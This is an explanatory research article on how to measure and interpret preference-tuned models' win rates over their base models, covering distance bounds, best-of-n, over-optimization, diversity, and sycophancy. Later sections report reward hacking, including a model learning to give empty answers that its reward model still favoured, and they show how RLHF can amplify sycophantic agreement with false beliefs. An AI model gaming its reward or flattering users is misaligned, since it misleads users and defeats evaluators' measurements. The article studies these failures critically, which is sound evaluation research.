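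A less noisy method computes the KL between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of a sampled answer, then adds up the values. The expected total is the same, but each position's value no longer depends on which token the model drew there. TV is easier to estimate because every sample contributes a number between 0 and 1. That number is 1 minus the ratio of the base's probability to the tuned model's, or zero if the base's probability is higher.

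KL for whole answers usually grows with length, so a model that writes twice as much as another can have a higher KL even if tuning has changed its choice of each token no more. But in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found large variation in the length of tuned models' answers that the estimated KL did not reflect. They add that models with the same KL can behave in radically different ways.

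### How distance limits the win rate

If two models often write the same answers, neither can win much more than half the time. This overlap sets an upper limit on the win rate, counting ties as half a win, provided that swapping the two answers also swaps the verdict. The MT-Bench order-swap rule guarantees that condition for the combined verdicts.

The overlap between the two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities, and it equals 1 − TV. In the example, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.8. Each model behaves as if it drew its answer from a shared distribution with probability 1 − TV, and from a distribution of its own otherwise.

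Both models draw from the shared pool with probability (1 − TV)². In those cases the judge compares two independent draws from the same pool, so the win rate is exactly 50%. Even if the tuned model wins every other comparison, its overall win rate W can be no higher than:

$$W \le 1 - \frac{(1 - TV)^2}{2}$$

The same limit holds for a whole prompt set if TV is averaged over the prompts. A win rate of 70% requires (1 − TV)² to be at most 0.6, so TV must be at least about 0.23. A model can reach the limit by replacing the base's worst answers with answers better than anything the base writes.

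Gui and colleagues derived the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence, assuming that the judge ranks all answers consistently and that exact ties are negligible. The table inverts both limits to give the smallest distance compatible with each win rate.

| Win rate | Smallest TV | Smallest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
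| 90% | 0.55 | 1.30 |

A small change can therefore produce a clear lead. Bernardelle and Demartini's pooled models beat OpenHermes by 19.1 points at their peak, equivalent to a win rate of 59.6%. If the judge treated both models alike, a lead of this size requires a total variation (TV) distance of only 0.10.

Greedy decoding gives a simpler limit because each model has one answer per prompt. If the answers differ on a share d of the prompts, the win rate is at most (1 + d)/2. A win rate of 70% therefore means the answers differ on at least 40% of the prompts.

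### Large distances with no winner

TV sets only an upper limit on how far a judge's verdicts can depart from an even split. If tuning changed a model only by making it open every answer with a greeting that its base never uses, TV would be 1, but a judge that ignored greetings would still split its verdicts evenly.

Small changes can also accumulate over a long answer. Suppose there are two equally good words to choose from at every position in a 300-token answer. The base model chooses each word half the time, and the tuned model chooses one of them 60% of the time. At a single position, TV is 0.1 and KL is 0.02 nats. Over the whole answer, TV is 0.92 and KL is 6.0 nats, yet the win rate is 50%.

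For long chat answers, TV is therefore likely to be close to 1 after almost any tuning, so we learn little from a high value and much more from a low one, which rules out a large win rate.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The base's weights do not change, but the returned answers have a different distribution from ordinary ones. The method shows how far a model has to move from the base's distribution to win often.

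If the judge agrees with the reward model, the win rate is easy to derive. Draw n + 1 answers from the base and give one of them to the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent holds the best answer with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins the rest:

$$W = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

To find the KL, let u be the share of the base's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the n draws could be the winner. The average of log u over the returned answers is −1/n, which gives:

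$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 0.92 |

The smallest KL that allows an 80% win rate is 0.62 nats, and best-of-4 needs only slightly more. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n always comes within 1 percentage point of the highest possible win rate at the same KL. Other ways of choosing answers need more KL for the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that keeps sampling until an answer passes a score threshold, which by their formulas needs 0.92 nats to win 80% of comparisons.

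Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats and wins 99.9% of the time, while the model with slightly different word habits from the word-choice example has a KL of 6.0 nats and wins half the time.

Gui and colleagues state the two best-of-n formulas as equalities, but Beirami and colleagues prove that they are upper bounds. The formulas assume that no two draws are the same, which fails when the base has few likely answers. With two equally likely answers, best-of-4 wins 71.9% of the time with a KL of 0.46 nats. The win rate cannot pass 75% for any n, because the base also gives the better answer half the time, which results in a tie. On real prompts with short factual answers, such as the capital of France, the KL formula was already far too high at n = 20. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore uses the KL formula as an upper bound.

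*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-n falls well short of the best trade-off unless n is about 50. This is compatible with the claim that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, because the paper measures average reward. Unlike win rate, which depends only on how the answers rank, average reward also depends on how much better one answer is than another. The paper's alternative comes closer to the best trade-off at small n by sometimes picking a lower-scoring answer, with a setting that controls how often.

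### Over-optimization

The best-of-n win rates apply when the judge agrees with the reward model. Reward models make mistakes, and the harder a method searches for high scores, the more often it finds answers that the reward model overrates. As KL grows, judged quality can therefore rise at first and then fall, which researchers call over-optimization.

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are bad, but a flaw in the reward model makes it rank them above all the others, which it ranks correctly. The more answers best-of-n draws, the more likely it is to return one of the bad answers.

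| n | KL (nats) | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to a reliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 77% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 82% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 52% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 8% |

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave an early demonstration with real models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained summarization models against a reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries more after light optimization, but heavy optimization made them worse even though the predicted reward kept rising.

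In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

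The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL increased, both for DPO and for two related methods. The decline that Xiao and colleagues saw with more extreme training pairs, which they attributed to overfitting, may be another example.

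Because of over-optimization, the same win rate can occur at two different KLs. In the example with flawed answers, best-of-4 and best-of-21 both win about 77% of comparisons under the reliable judge, with KLs of 0.64 and 2.09 nats. Further optimization would raise the win rate from best-of-4 but lower it from best-of-21. Researchers can tell these cases apart by plotting win rate against KL for several checkpoints.

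### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Measuring it requires only the pairs, with no new answers or judge.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset, a DPO-tuned Mistral called Zephyr ranked only 42% correctly, while a model that optimized the DPO objective perfectly would have ranked 90% to 100% correctly, depending on β. Part of the reason is that preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised Zephyr's score to 54%, barely better than chance.

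The DPO loss also makes wrong rankings hard to reverse. If the reference model gives the rejected answer e^c times the probability of the preferred one, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls to:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the earlier example, where the rejected answer was 8 times as likely, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.595 with β at 0.1 before the model ranks the preferred answer higher. But the log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by 50 nats, and then the loss has to fall to 0.007. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO. For Pythia, the loss on held-out data was lowest when training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly.

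One study compared ranking accuracy with win rate by following Pythia through one pass over its training data. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 500 training prompts against the reference model's. Both measures rose at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

In that run, however, the win rate moved only between about 63% and 66%, and with 500 prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they varied how much the reference model counted in the DPO loss and trained each version for five passes. The win rates ranged from about 60% to 85%, and again the two measures moved together only in models that stayed near the reference. The researchers measured nearness by the change in the model's weights, so the results do not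 directly show the KL at which the two measures stop moving together.

Ranking accuracy can show that a model has learned the preferences in its data before its answers change enough for a judge to detect the difference. It cannot replace the win rate, because a model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them.

### Testing sampled answers for a difference

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can still compare samples of its answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a test for whether a change to the prompt or the model shifts the distribution of answers. Applied to a tuned model and its base, it works as follows:

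1. Draw k answers to the same prompt from each model.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of pairs of answers.
3. Compare the similarities among the base's own answers with the similarities between the base's answers and the tuned model's. The size of the difference between these two sets is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the answers between the models many times and recompute the effect size each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an effect at least as large as the real one.

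The similarities among the base's own answers play the same part as a self-comparison with a judge.

The number of answers limits which differences the test can detect. With three answers from each model, there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so the p-value can hardly go below 0.05. With ten from each, there are 184,756 ways to divide them equally. Testing many prompts also produces false positives. If tuning had no effect, testing 80 prompts at the 5% level would produce about 4, and the threshold has to allow for this.

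Such a test can detect a change in content that doesn't affect quality. If the base recommends one of two equally good treatments and the tuned model recommends the other, a judge may call a tie every time, but the embeddings will probably differ. The test misses differences that don't affect the similarity scores. As Rauba and colleagues point out, a non-significant result does not show that the two distributions are the same.

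### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier that guesses whether the base or the tuned model wrote an answer also measures distance. With equal numbers of answers from each model, no classifier can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions. If a classifier is right on 80% of new answers, TV must be at least 0.6.

Detectors of AI-written text are related classifiers. Basani and Chen (2025) describe one called DivEye in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*. DivEye uses a small language model, usually GPT-2, to compute each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. It summarizes the sequence in nine numbers. Four describe the overall distribution of surprisal, including its mean and variance, and the other five describe how surprisal changes from token to token. A simple classifier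 uses these numbers to classify the text as human-written or machine-written.

On a benchmark covering many subjects and AI models, DivEye correctly identified 74% of human texts and 83% of machine texts. As before, this implies that TV between the two kinds of text is at least 0.56. Features describing how quickly surprisal speeds up or slows down contributed most to its decisions, which suggests that the way predictability varies through a text can reveal its source even when average predictability does not.

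Some model releases, such as Olmo 3, include checkpoints from each stage of training. Running the same detector on answers from the pretrained, SFT and DPO checkpoints could show at which stage the model's writing is easiest to recognize as a machine's. A classifier trained to distinguish the SFT checkpoint's answers from the DPO checkpoint's would measure the effect of preference tuning alone more directly.

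Classifiers can pick up consistent habits of style that a judge ignores or considers harmless. But a single stock phrase could make a classifier almost perfect, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much a reader would notice. Retraining it without the most telling features would show whether anything else had changed.

### Answer diversity

Preference tuning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. A judge that compares one answer from each model may not detect this. Suppose the base model gives nine equally good answers to a question equally often, while the tuned model always gives the same one of the nine. The judge has no reason to prefer either model, yet TV is 0.89 and KL is 2.2 nats.

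In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured diversity by drawing ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu then grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters into clusters. The pretrained Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question, out of a possible 10, and the instruct version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the pretrained model and 28.5% for the instruct model.

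These figures probably exaggerate the loss of diversity in ordinary use. The main experiments appear to have cut answers off at 40 tokens, which leaves little room for variety. In a separate test on 50 questions, the instruct model averaged 3.02 clusters with a 40-token limit but 8.30 with a 200-token limit. Even with the longer limit, all ten of its answers fell into one cluster on 8% of questions, compared with almost none for the pretrained model.

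The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, the instruct model's answers formed a single cluster 40% of the time when Liu compared letters and 79% when he compared embeddings, so many answers made the same point in different words.

The Qwen comparison also covers everything that happened between pretraining and the final instruct model. Liu separated the stages for two other models:

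| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 9.28 clusters | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 9.46 clusters | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu offers only weak evidence that DPO causes the loss of diversity and that SFT largely preserves it. In Zephyr, SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 clusters, and the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.5% after SFT to 4% after DPO, a difference of five questions. In Tulu 3, diversity rose slightly in the last stage, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. How much diversity a model loses seems to depend on its training recipe, so researchers need to measure the loss separately for each tuned model and its base.

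## What a win over the base says about alignment

A tuned model beats its base when a particular judge prefers the tuned model's answers on a particular set of prompts. Whether the tuned model is also better aligned depends on the standard for alignment. Researchers often want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a judge can prefer an answer that isn't all three.

### The theoretical case for win rate

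In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the strongest defence of the measure. They prove that when only preference data is available, a form of win rate is the only evaluation that meets two reasonable conditions.

In their account, preference data comes from a distribution of prompts, two sources of answers, and a rater who prefers one answer to the other with some probability. When a tuned model is compared with its base, the two models are the sources of answers.

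The first condition is that, for a single prompt and one fixed answer from each model, the tuned model's score must rise with the probability that the rater prefers its answer. The second condition is that prompts and answers count in proportion to how often they occur. If 70% of prompts are about cooking and 30% are about law, the overall score must be 0.7 times the cooking score plus 0.3 times the law score. The same rule applies to mixtures of answers from either model.

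These conditions settle almost everything. Any evaluation breaks down into single cases, each with one prompt and two answers. The first condition fixes how to score a case, and the second requires a weighted average of the cases:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\bigl[\,h\bigl(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here y is the tuned model's answer, y₀ is the base model's answer, p is the probability that the rater prefers y to y₀, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves p unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because researchers compute it on a fixed set of answers, some of which the model would rarely write.

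The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose raters prefer model A's answer to the base's 60% of the time on every prompt. They prefer model B's answer 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But if h converts each probability to log odds before averaging, B scores higher, 0.78 against 0.41. Both choices are reasonable, since under the Bradley–Terry model averaging log odds amounts to comparing average rewards.

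A larger limitation is that the theorem takes the preferences as given. It applies equally to the preferences of doctors, paid annotators or GPT-4, and to prompts of any kind. It also assumes that the evaluator has the preferences that matter. This was guaranteed in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, because they trained a judge and used it both to relabel the preference data and to compute win rates. In most comparisons the LLM judge stands in for people, but on MT-Bench GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when two models were close in quality.

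The theory also helps with results near 50%. For SFT on the preferred answer from each pair, Zhang and Ranganath derive the win rate over the starting model that ideal training would give:

$$W = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)\bigr]$$

For each of the starting model's answers, p̄ is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer from the same model. If raters like all the answers equally, the variance of p̄ is zero and the win rate stays at 50%. If they rank the answers consistently, p̄ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is 66.7%, the same as for best-of-2 sampling. A narrow win can therefore mean that there was little room to improve on the starting model, and is not evidence of poor alignment.

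### Experts judging against a stated standard

One way to decide whose preferences count is to choose a standard openly and ask the people who know it best. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts wrote or approved about 2,800 example answers and collected 5,400 preference pairs. The researchers say the framework does not represent what Muslims in general believe.

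The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The baseline had already gone through SFT and DPO on general data, so it was far from a raw pretrained model. The second version added the experts' example answers to the SFT data and kept the baseline's DPO stage. The third also added the experts' preference pairs to the DPO data. The experts' data made up only about 0.1% of the SFT examples and 3% of the preference pairs.

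Three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They could choose either answer, call a tie if both were good, or mark both as failures.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, then new SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline, then new SFT and preference data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
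| New SFT data, then new SFT and preference data | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The experts clearly preferred both new models to the baseline. The "both fail" column shows how often neither answer was acceptable, which a win rate does not show. In the second comparison, the winning model's answer was inadequate in at least 18.8% of judgments. A judge with only one tie option would probably have recorded those cases as ties, and they would have made up 45% of all ties.

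It is much less clear whether the new preference pairs helped. The model without them had the higher win rate against the baseline (51.3% versus 45.8%), but the model with them led in the direct comparison, 28.0% to 20.9%. Such reversals make indirect comparisons unsafe. The direct lead was also not statistically significant (p = .166) once Sencar and colleagues combined the three verdicts on each prompt.

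They suggest that the new preference data made some answers worse, because many prompts marked "both fail" for the model trained with that data were not marked that way for the model trained without it. Inconsistent judging probably explains part of this. For one of the three teams, only 4.8% of those prompts were also marked "both fail" in the other comparison, and the model trained without the new data won on 28.6%. On the remaining two-thirds, the experts either preferred the baseline's answer or called a tie, which they were supposed to do only if both answers were good. If the baseline gave the same answer in both comparisons, the experts judged it a failure in one and good in the other.

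The experts often disagreed with one another too. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.18 for the first comparison and only 0.04 for the direct one. But all three experts favored the same side overall in every comparison. Their verdicts are much better evidence that the new data improved the model on average than that it improved any particular answer.

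The result also depended heavily on who had written the prompts. Each of the three experts wrote 50 prompts to test the same framework, and all three judged every set. Yet the model with the new SFT data beat the baseline in 80.0% of judgments on the first expert's prompts, 33.3% on the second's and 40.7% on the third's.

Length may account for some of the lead over the baseline, since the new models' answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's, but it cannot explain the result of the direct comparison, where the average lengths were almost the same.

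The change that the experts saw would not have shown up on standard benchmarks. On a test of Islamic knowledge, the baseline scored 74.2% and both new models scored 74.0%. The new data seems to have changed how the model used its knowledge, such as whether it distinguished scholarly consensus from a disputed view.

### High win rates and lost accuracy

A tuned model can also win more often while getting worse at other things. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) tuned four models with DPO and with their own method, MMPO. They had GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each tuned model with its SFT starting point on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, and corrected the win rates for length. They also measured the same models' average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding, knowledge and reasoning.

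The next table shows two DPO-tuned versions of each model: the one with the best accuracy and the one with the best win rate.

| Model | Most accurate version: accuracy | Its win rate | Most preferred version: accuracy | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
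| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

Choosing the 360-million-parameter model with the best win rate lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised win rate by 15 points. The same choice at 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and raised win rate by only half a point, which is well within the noise for 805 prompts.

The table exaggerates the conflict, though. The most accurate version is by definition at least as accurate as every other, so some loss would appear even if accuracy and win rate were unrelated. Both versions are also tuned models, so the gaps do not show how much DPO reduced accuracy relative to the starting model. It is safer to conclude that models with similar win rates can have different abilities. At 8 billion parameters, the best win rates for DPO and MMPO were 64.5% and 63.4%, but the DPO model was 2.6 points more accurate.

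*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses with weak judges. It used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. The same judge then compared the tuned model with its SFT starting point, so any flaw in the judge that training exploited would also raise the win rate. Three of the four judges in the table are reward models, and DeBERTa is a deliberately weak one. Each cell gives the average win rate over three runs and the change in accuracy on seven benchmarks, after training for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs.

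| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 74%, −11.5 points | 98%, −5.3 points | 79%, −12.4 points |
| Beaver | 86%, −1.3 points | 60%, 0.0 points | 55%, −9.6 points |
| Skywork | 77%, +0.2 points | 61%, +1.2 points | 74%, +0.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 86%, +0.1 points | 85%, +0.5 points | 69%, +0.3 points |

The largest accuracy losses are averages over runs that vary enormously, including some in which the model collapsed. Qwen with DeBERTa is the clearest case of a model beating its base while losing accuracy, because its win rate was close to 98% and its accuracy fell by a similar amount in every run. With GPT-5-mini, Qwen won 85% of comparisons and lost no accuracy.

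A very high win rate does not by itself indicate a problem. When the researchers trained for helpfulness instead, the tuned Llama had a 96% win rate under DeBERTa, and its accuracy rose by 2.2 points. A stronger judge does not rule out collapse either. Average accuracy fell by about 10 points in all three models that Oh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with Skywork, though their win rates of 43% to 53% were low enough to give some warning.

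In the most extreme case, Gemma learned to write nothing. Its answers averaged 206 characters before training with Beaver, 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet Beaver gave the model a win rate above 70%. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa, when asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election had not been rigged. Reading a few answers would have exposed both of these severe forms of over-optimization.

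### Style against facts and safety

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that one model is better aligned than another only if it scores higher on all three of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The paper combines 19 benchmarks into these three scores, which serve as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

They applied it to three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on different SFT data, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The last column is the change in Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4 as judge.

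| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judged score rose for all three models, but none became better aligned by this definition, because knowledge fell in each. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from noise. Safety improved, most in the model with the largest Arena-Hard gain, so the judge's preferences were not entirely unrelated to alignment. Knowledge is also a debatable measure of honesty, because a model can honestly report that it no longer has a fact, or deceptively contradict a fact it has retained.

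Later results suggest the loss of knowledge is avoidable. Oh and colleagues found no loss with GPT-5-mini as judge, and the expert data used by Sencar and colleagues changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the DPO-tuned Magpie model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again to find out what the judge rewarded. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers sarcastically without changing the facts lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%.

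The comparison is a little unfair because sarcasm affects a whole answer, while a false fact may take up one sentence. But a user who relies on that sentence will care far more about the error than the tone. A tuned model that became friendlier and slightly less accurate could easily beat its base under an LLM judge.

The researchers also asked judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the models they tested, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. They conclude that judges give style the most weight. But a judge may instead form an overall impression and then give a style rating to match, so the altered answers are better evidence.

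Their comparison of leaderboards is weaker still because it covers only eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes in Chatbot Arena but at only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 is about −0.4 to 0.9.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, is a particular problem for win rates because raters may like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier work in which optimizing Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy. It also reviews a study in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

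*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition for this. Preference tuning increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the base model's highest-reward answers, even if their average reward is no higher than that of other answers.

For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model corrects it 70% of the time and agrees 30% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Half of the agreeing answers are clumsy and have a reward of 0, while the other half are warm and fluent and have a reward of 2. Both kinds of answer then average 1, but all the top scores go to agreement. The optimal tuned model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, and a judge with the same preferences as the reward would give these results:

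| Model | Agrees with the false belief | Win rate over the base, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 50% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 40% | 63% |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 62% | 75% |

The model with the best win rate is also the most likely to mislead the user. The problem is in the raters' preferences, so neither more prompts nor a judge that matched the raters perfectly would fix it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, notes that preference tuning can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparison data. It recommends asking the model questions with known answers several times, with the user holding different views, and measuring agreement and correctness separately. Running that test on both the tuned model and its base would show whether some of the wins came from flattery.

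### Predicting what people do

Tuning towards answers that people approve of may also make a model worse at predicting how people behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pretrained models with the versions their developers released after further training, usually SFT followed by preference tuning. They gave each model the history of a game up to a point where a real person had to make a decision, such as whether to accept an offer. They used no judge, and measured how well the probabilities the model assigned to each choice correlated with what people did.

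The table counts the pairs in which each version had the higher correlation. It leaves out pairs in which neither model predicted people well, or in which either model gave the valid choices a combined probability below 80% on average.

| Setting | Pretrained model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
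| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four repeated games, the pretrained model was ahead of the tuned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. The prompt format does not explain this, because the pretrained models still won about five times as often as they lost both when the two versions received plain text and when they received the tuned model's chat format.

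Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning makes models expect people to behave as they should. This expectation works well in one-shot games, where people come fairly close to the textbook solution. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. The bargaining data fits this explanation, because the tuned model was better in 61 of 93 pairs in the first round, before there was any history, but in only 4 of 86 from the second round on. A general loss of ability would have hurt the tuned models in every setting.

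The result is less uniform than the count of wins suggests. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, and related models are not independent evidence, although base models had the advantage in all seven of the largest families. The size of the advantage also varied by game and model size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest, compared with 0.04 and 0.11 in matrix games. The study also cannot separate the effects of preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning.

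A model can become worse at predicting human behaviour without becoming less aligned. An assistant should usually recommend a fair offer, whether or not most people would make one. But a researcher who uses a language model to simulate voters or customers needs it to predict what people actually do, and for that purpose the tuned model can be the wrong choice even if judges prefer its answers to the base model's.

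### Rare failures

Win rates are least useful for detecting rare, serious failures. Suppose a tuned model wins 60% of comparisons with its base, with no ties. If a second tuned model is identical except that it gives a dangerous answer on 1 prompt in 1,000, and it loses all of those comparisons, its win rate is still 59.94%.

With the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, more than 50 times the difference between these two models. Distinguishing the two win rates reliably would take about 10 million verdicts for each model. There is also a 45% chance that none of the 805 prompts would produce a dangerous answer, but a service that answers a million prompts a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

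For the same reason, the win rate can hide improvements. If tuning reduced dangerous answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it would remove 90% of them but could change the win rate by only about one percentage point.

This insensitivity follows from the second of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, that every prompt counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Changing h barely helps. Even if raters prefer the dangerous answer only 1 time in 1,000, the average log odds fall only from 0.405 to 0.398. Raters might also reject a useless answer just as consistently, so their preferences alone cannot show which answer would have hurt someone. An evaluation that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes has to break the second condition and use information about harm from outside the preference data.

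Counting dangerous answers directly is far more efficient. About 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 time in 1,000. If n prompts produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Choosing the right prompts helps even more. Suppose all the dangerous answers come from questions about drug doses, which make up 1% of prompts and get a dangerous answer 10% of the time. Then 29 of those questions are enough for a 95% chance of finding a failure. But it is hard to know which kind of question to test, and finding no failures on drug doses does not rule out failures on other topics.

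### What each result supports

A claim about alignment should specify which behaviour improved and which people or test measured it. The claims below are all about prompts similar to those tested.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge prefers the tuned model | The tuning moved answers towards that judge's preferences | People would agree, or the answers are more truthful |
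| Blinded experts prefer the tuned model under a stated standard | The answers fit that standard better on average | The answers are good enough to use, or other groups would prefer them |
| Experts mark fewer of the tuned model's answers as failures | More answers are acceptable by that standard | The remaining failures are harmless |
| Benchmark accuracy stays the same | The abilities that the benchmarks test have survived | The model is honest about what it knows |
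| The tuned model agrees less often with users' false beliefs, and still agrees with true ones | The model is less sycophantic | The model is safer in other ways |
| No dangerous answers in 3,000 prompts | The failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 | The model is safe with users who try to provoke failures |
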